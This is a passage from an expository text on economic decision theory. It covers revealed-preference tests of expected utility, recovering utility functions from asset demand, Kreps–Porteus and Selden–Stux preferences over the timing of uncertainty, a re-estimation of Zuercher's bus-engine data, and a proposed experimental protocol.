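Some utility function over bundles of tickets fits these purchases, since she couldn't afford the second bundle when she chose the first. But she can't be a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser with fixed beliefs. A risk-averse person values an extra dollar less in the outcome where she already has more. The first time, she buys more home tickets than others although they cost 1.5 times as much, so she must think a home win at least 1.5 times as likely as the alternative, which means a probability of at least 60%. The second time, she buys fewer home tickets than others although they cost only 1.2 times as much, so her probability must be at most about 55%.

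The general test works the same way. The observer pairs larger amounts with smaller ones, taken from any purchases and any states, so that each purchase and each state appears as often among the larger amounts as among the smaller ones. The unknown probabilities then cancel, and so does the unknown value of an extra dollar of budget at each purchase. The observer divides the price of each larger amount by the price of the smaller amount paired with it, then multiplies the results. The product must not exceed 1 for any such set of pairs. For the fan, it is 60/40 × 50/60 = 1.25, so the fan fails the test. Echenique and Kota Saito proved in 2015 that a list of purchases passes this test if and only if some risk-averse subjective expected-utility maximiser could have made it.

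The test is stricter if the observer knows the probabilities. We divide each price by the probability of its state, and the states no longer have to balance. If a fair coin decided which ticket paid out, the fan's first purchase alone would rule out risk-averse expected utility, because she bought more of the more expensive ticket.

Echenique points out that these tests check for risk aversion as well as expected utility, so an expected-utility maximiser who enjoys gambling can fail them. Polisson and colleagues published a method in 2017 that does not assume risk aversion. It only requires finding utilities at zero and at the amounts people bought, which reduces the test to a finite list of inequalities.

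Less is known about testing probabilistic sophistication. Larry Epstein found in 2000 that a probabilistically sophisticated buyer can't buy more of the more expensive ticket at one set of prices and then do the same when the other ticket is more expensive. The fan passes this test, because home tickets cost more both times. But someone can pass without being probabilistically sophisticated, and Echenique describes finding a sufficient condition as an open problem.

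Passing any of these tests shows only that at least one utility function fits the choices. Suppose tickets that pay $100 on heads cost $30 and tickets that pay $100 on tails cost $60. A buyer who knows the coin is fair spends $240 on four heads tickets and two tails tickets. Her marginal utility at $400 must be half her marginal utility at $200, because heads tickets cost half as much. Logarithmic utility fits this purchase, since its marginal utility halves whenever the payoff doubles. An exponential utility function whose marginal utility halves with every extra $200 also fits. With twice the budget, she would buy eight heads tickets and four tails tickets under logarithmic utility, but about 6.7 and 4.7 under exponential utility. Observing that second purchase would distinguish these two functions, but many other utility functions would still fit both purchases.

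### Recovering utility from demand

To recover a single utility function, the observer needs to know the agent's *demand function*, which is what the agent would buy at every price and income. Green, Lau and Polemarchakis (1979), in *Identifiability of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Function from Asset Demands*, showed that an investor's demand for risky assets can identify their utility for wealth. The observer must know the joint distribution of the assets' returns, and the utility function must be *analytic* from zero wealth upwards. An analytic function is so smooth that its shape near one point determines it everywhere. Dybvig and Polemarchakis (1981) found that the utility function need not be analytic if the investor can also buy a riskless asset. The observer then needs to know only the mean and variance of a single risky asset's return.

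Polemarchakis and Selden (1984), in *On the Recoverability of Risk and Time Preferences*, extended these results to people who also decide how much to spend now. The riskless asset helps because the investor's first small step into risk reveals the curvature of their utility. Suppose a safe asset costs $1 and pays $1, and a risky one pays $0.50 or $1.50 with equal chances. For small holdings,

discount on the risky asset ≈ absolute risk aversion × variance × units held

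An investor with $100 in the safe asset buys four units of the risky one when it costs 99¢. The discount is 0.01 and the variance is 0.25, so their absolute risk aversion is about 0.01/(0.25 × 4) = 0.01, the same as that of a logarithmic utility function at $100. By repeating the measurement at every level of wealth, the observer recovers the whole function up to origin and unit. To find the investor's attitude to uneven spending, the observer looks at how they trade spending now against certain spending later, at prices where they hold only the safe asset.

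To recover the utility function without a safe asset, the observer needs at least two risky assets, all the moments of their returns and an analytic utility function. With only one risky asset to invest in, recovery generally fails, because once we know how much the investor spends now, there is no portfolio choice left to observe. In one of Polemarchakis and Selden's examples, savings depend only on the product of two numbers, one for how much the investor cares about the future and one for how highly they value a gamble. Someone with 1 and 0.4 therefore saves as much as someone with 0.8 and 0.5. Recovery is possible if we assume that the investor has the same utility function in both periods, apart from a constant discount on the second.

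These theorems identify an investor's utility function if their attitude to risk fits expected utility, but they don't establish that it does. In *Incomplete Markets and the Observability of Risk Preference Properties* (1981), Polemarchakis and Selden consider markets with fewer independent assets than states, where investors can buy only some combinations of payoffs. They prove that, under a mild condition, for any expected-utility maximiser in such a market there is another agent with the same demand function whose preferences violate expected utility and differ from the maximiser's only over payoffs that nobody can buy.

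Data on how often people choose each option have a similar limitation. According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that these frequencies identify the underlying preferences if we assume those preferences satisfy expected utility.

The utility function is even harder to identify from a series of decisions over time. Kubler (2004), in *Is intertemporal choice theory testable?*, assumes an observer who knows all the probabilities and sees what a household would do at every point in the tree, including branches that never happen. Almost any such record fits some Kreps–Porteus agent. In their theory, the value of spending today may depend on the utility the agent expects from tomorrow onwards. That expectation differs at almost every point, so the observer never sees the same situation twice and can attribute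 any odd choice to it. Only the last portfolio choice before the household's planning horizon ends is testable, in the same way as the fan's tickets. Since Kreps–Porteus agents always carry out their plans, Kubler concludes that market data can't reveal inconsistency over time either. For example, the choices of someone who keeps giving in to temptation would also fit an agent who had planned them all.

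### Two investors who trade alike and disagree about timing

Market data can also fail to reveal an agent's attitude to when uncertainty is resolved, even when we know the form of the agent's preferences. We saw earlier that standard models can't in general combine consistency over time, indifference to when uncertainty is resolved, and separate attitudes to risk and to uneven spending. Kreps and Porteus's model always has the first property, while Selden and Stux's always has the other two.

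Kubler and colleagues looked for a setting in which all three properties hold. Their investor repeatedly divides wealth between spending and assets, with constant relative risk aversion and a constant elasticity of intertemporal substitution. They prove that a Selden–Stux investor of this kind is consistent over time if and only if returns satisfy a condition they call *identical certainty equivalent return*. Let Rₜ₊₁ be the return on the investor's best portfolio between dates t and t + 1, and let relative risk aversion be 1 − α. The certain return that the investor would find equally good is

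R̂ₜ₊₁ = (Eₜ[Rₜ₊₁^α])^(1/α)

Under this condition, R̂ₜ₊₁ can change from one date to the next, but it can't depend on what has happened up to date t. Independent and identically distributed returns satisfy the condition.

Under this condition, a richer branch of the tree is a scaled-up copy of a poorer one. The investor saves the same share of wealth on both and has no reason to change the plan after learning which branch they are on. A Kreps–Porteus investor with the same two attitudes then has exactly the same demands.

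For example, suppose an investor with a relative risk aversion of 2 will spend either $40,000 or $60,000 next year, with equal chances. The year after, she will spend either 0.75 or 1.5 times that amount, also with equal chances. At this level of risk aversion, she values the second gamble exactly as much as a certain repeat of the previous year's spending, whichever amount that was.

- A Kreps–Porteus investor works backwards. The two branches are as good as a steady $40,000 and a steady $60,000, and a gamble between those is worth $48,000.
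- A Selden–Stux investor values each year separately, as seen from today. Next year's gamble is worth $48,000. Spending in the following year will be $30,000, $45,000, $60,000 or $90,000, and that gamble is worth $48,000 too.

Now suppose she could learn both years' spending at the start of next year. The Selden–Stux value stays at $48,000. If the Kreps–Porteus investor has an elasticity of 2 and gives both years equal weight, her value rises to about $49,100, so she would give up about 2% of her spending to learn it early.

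She can never buy this version in the market. To know next year exactly what she will spend the year after, she would need assets that were riskless from then on. The condition would require the same riskless return on every branch, but in the early version her spending falls by a quarter on some branches and rises by half on others. The models differ only on trees like this one, which no investor in such a market can buy.

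An economy of Kreps–Porteus investors would have the same asset prices as one of Selden–Stux investors, but the two types can differ greatly in how much consumption they would give up for early resolution. If consumption growth is independent from year to year, relative risk aversion is 10 and the elasticity is 1.5, the Kreps–Porteus investor would give up about 9.5% and the Selden–Stux investor nothing.

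If returns violate the condition, the two investors' demands can differ, and the Selden–Stux investor starts to revise her plans. Kubler and colleagues estimate the loss to an investor who foresees the revisions but can't prevent them. With a realistic process for asset prices and a risk aversion of 10, it is about 1% for elasticities between 0.5 and 0.75, and about 4% for an elasticity of 1.5. An observer might use such returns to distinguish the models, but would have to trust the assumed formulas, because the investors still never choose between early and late news.

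### Harold Zuercher's bus engines

Re-estimating a well-known data set shows how much this trust can matter. Harold Zuercher managed a fleet of buses and decided each month whether to replace each engine. Replacing an engine had a large immediate cost, while keeping it led to maintenance costs that rose with its mileage. John Rust's 1987 analysis of these decisions assumed that Zuercher was risk-neutral and indifferent to when uncertainty was resolved. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* drops both assumptions and uses a version of Epstein and Zin's formula that allows for negative payoffs. In this model, timing matters because replacing an engine settles some of the uncertainty about its future early, while keeping it leaves that uncertainty open.

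Zuercher prefers late resolution if the parameter for uneven spending is larger than the one for risk. The estimates are 0.56 and 0.10, so he seems to prefer late resolution. But the standard error of the risk parameter is 0.51, larger than the gap between the two estimates. A test rejects indifference to timing only at the 10% level (p = 0.097).

Zuercher was never offered a choice between early and late news, so the researchers estimated his preference by choosing all the parameters together to fit how often he replaced engines at each mileage. They fixed the monthly discount factor at 0.9, took the cost of an engine from Zuercher's own report and assumed that unobserved shocks to his payoffs were normally distributed. They left it to future research to determine whether such data can identify the parameters. Zuercher could also act on what he learned about his buses, so planning may have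 affected his choices. But planning is a reason to prefer early news, so it is unlikely to explain an estimated preference for late news, which a slightly wrong formula could easily produce.

The other estimates depend heavily on how the model treats timing. Allowing Zuercher to care about timing more than triples the estimated maintenance cost per mile. The sure monthly payment that would compensate him for losing his uncertain revenue is $120 in one version of the model and $61.60 in the other, but the paper's introduction and results section contradict each other about which figure belongs to which version.

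### A protocol for an observer

An observer who can run an experiment doesn't have to infer attitudes to timing from a formula. Consider again the worker who earns $40,000 this year and has an even chance of $40,000 or $80,000 next year. We can vary when she hears, and also whether she has an account that lets her save and borrow. If she is the expected-utility maximiser we described earlier, she will value the gamble at these sure incomes for next year:

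| | Hears before deciding how much to spend | Hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Account open | $58,000 | $56,100 |
| Account closed | $55,300 | $55,300 |

Only $55,300 lies halfway between $40,000 and $80,000 on her utility function for spending. With the account open, her answers also reflect what she can do with the money. The observer could proceed as follows:

1. Use a coin that the worker can't influence and has no other stake in. Keep the odds and the date of payment the same throughout.
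2. Close the account, and find her certainty equivalents for early and late news. Meissner and Pfeiffer came close to this by paying students in YouTube time.
3. Open the account, ask again, and record how much she spends this year and whether early news changes it.
4. Close the account again, and test the independence axiom with draws that take place immediately.
5. Ask whether she would pay to lose an option or to avoid news.

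Experimenters often ask many questions and pick one at random to count. They should make that draw before the worker has anything to plan, or the draw becomes another lottery that resolves late. Like Wallis's method for the hot man's swim, shower and beer, this procedure can't be used to test independence, so asking each subject a single question is safer for step 4.

The table shows what the observer can conclude. A dagger marks a pair of explanations that no pattern in the protocol separates.

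| What the worker does | Rules out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for early news only if the account is open, and changes her spending when she hears | A taste for early news as the reason | Planning |
| Pays for early news with the account closed | Expected utility over payoffs alone; planning through the account | A taste for early news, or a mental hidden action † |
| Pays for late news when she has nothing to decide | Planning of any kind | A taste for late news, or probability weights that depend on the delay |
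| Matches a late chance with the same smaller early chance, whatever the loser receives | A curved W in Kreps and Porteus's formula | Probability weights that depend on the delay |
| Violates independence in an immediate draw with the account closed | Planning; Kreps and Porteus's theory | A ranking that isn't linear in the probabilities, or feelings that the outcomes leave out |
| Pays to avoid news she could act on, but doesn't mind news she can't use | Planning; a taste for late news | She expects to change her plan |
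| With the account closed, keeps to a plan by refusing a swap she would accept in a fresh choice | A myopic or sophisticated agent | Machina's agent, or McClennen's resolute agent † |
| Any of the above | Neither explanation in the next column | One set of probabilities and utilities, or another with the same products † |

The two investors were indistinguishable in the market, but they differ in the second row. When the account is closed, the Kreps–Porteus investor pays for early news and the Selden–Stux investor doesn't.

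The observer can close an account, but can't stop the worker from mentally preparing for good or bad news, which Ergin and Sarver count as a hidden action. Asking her what she was thinking might help, but her answer would not be a choice. The same is true if we ask an agent whether it reasons like Machina's agent or McClennen's.

The last pair repeats the problem of the traveller's dollars and euros, which remains however many choices we record. *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) contains a recent version of the result, for data on how often an agent picks each option when it faces the same choice repeatedly. Even with such data, the observer has to measure utility in some other way. The problem is less pressing for a coin with known odds, because we can reasonably assume that the worker believes the odds and values a dollar equally on heads and tails, though her choices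 alone can't confirm either assumption.
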